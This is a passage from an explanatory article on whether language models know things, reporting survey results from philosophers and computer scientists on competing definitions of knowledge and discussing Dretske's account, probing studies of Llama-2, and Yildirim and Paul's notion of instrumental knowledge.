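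Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. The definition based on virtue did best overall, with 62 per cent of philosophers and 57 per cent of computer scientists agreeing with it. For justified true belief, the figures were 47 and 57 per cent. The knowledge bank did worst, with 84 per cent of philosophers and 57 per cent of computer scientists rejecting it. True belief divided the groups, as 49 per cent of philosophers disagreed with it and 52 per cent of computer scientists agreed. The survey did not mention that definition's requirement about consequences, however. Sixty per cent of philosophers rejected the definition based on predictions, while 31 per cent of computer scientists supported it and 36 per cent opposed it.

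Respondents also said whether language models know anything. The remaining answers were undecided or called the question unclear.

| Question | Philosophers: yes | Philosophers: no | Computer scientists: yes | Computer scientists: no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do language models know things now? | 11% | 54% | 34% | 31% |
| Could they in theory? | 24% | 33% | 55% | 21% |

Dretske's definition was not among the options. The closest is the one based on virtue, because it too depends on what caused the belief. Fierro and colleagues consider work by Eden Biran and colleagues a partial test of the virtue definition, because it sets aside facts that a model gets right without using the critical part of the question. For example, if a model gives the right native language for an author even when the question omits the author's name, it is guessing. Dretske would also deny that it knows, since the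 words that carry the information had no effect on its answer.

The cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul proposed a different division in 2024. They credit language models with "instrumental knowledge", which a model gains by using next-word prediction as an instrument, and ask how far it includes the structured models of the world behind people's "worldly knowledge". Goldstein and Levinstein cite some evidence of such structure, from experiments in which linear probes recovered the locations of places and the dates of events from the activations of Llama-2 models. But on Dretske's definition, a model with an orderly map of Australia in its activations might still not know where a particular town is, if the only text that mentioned the town could easily have been wrong.
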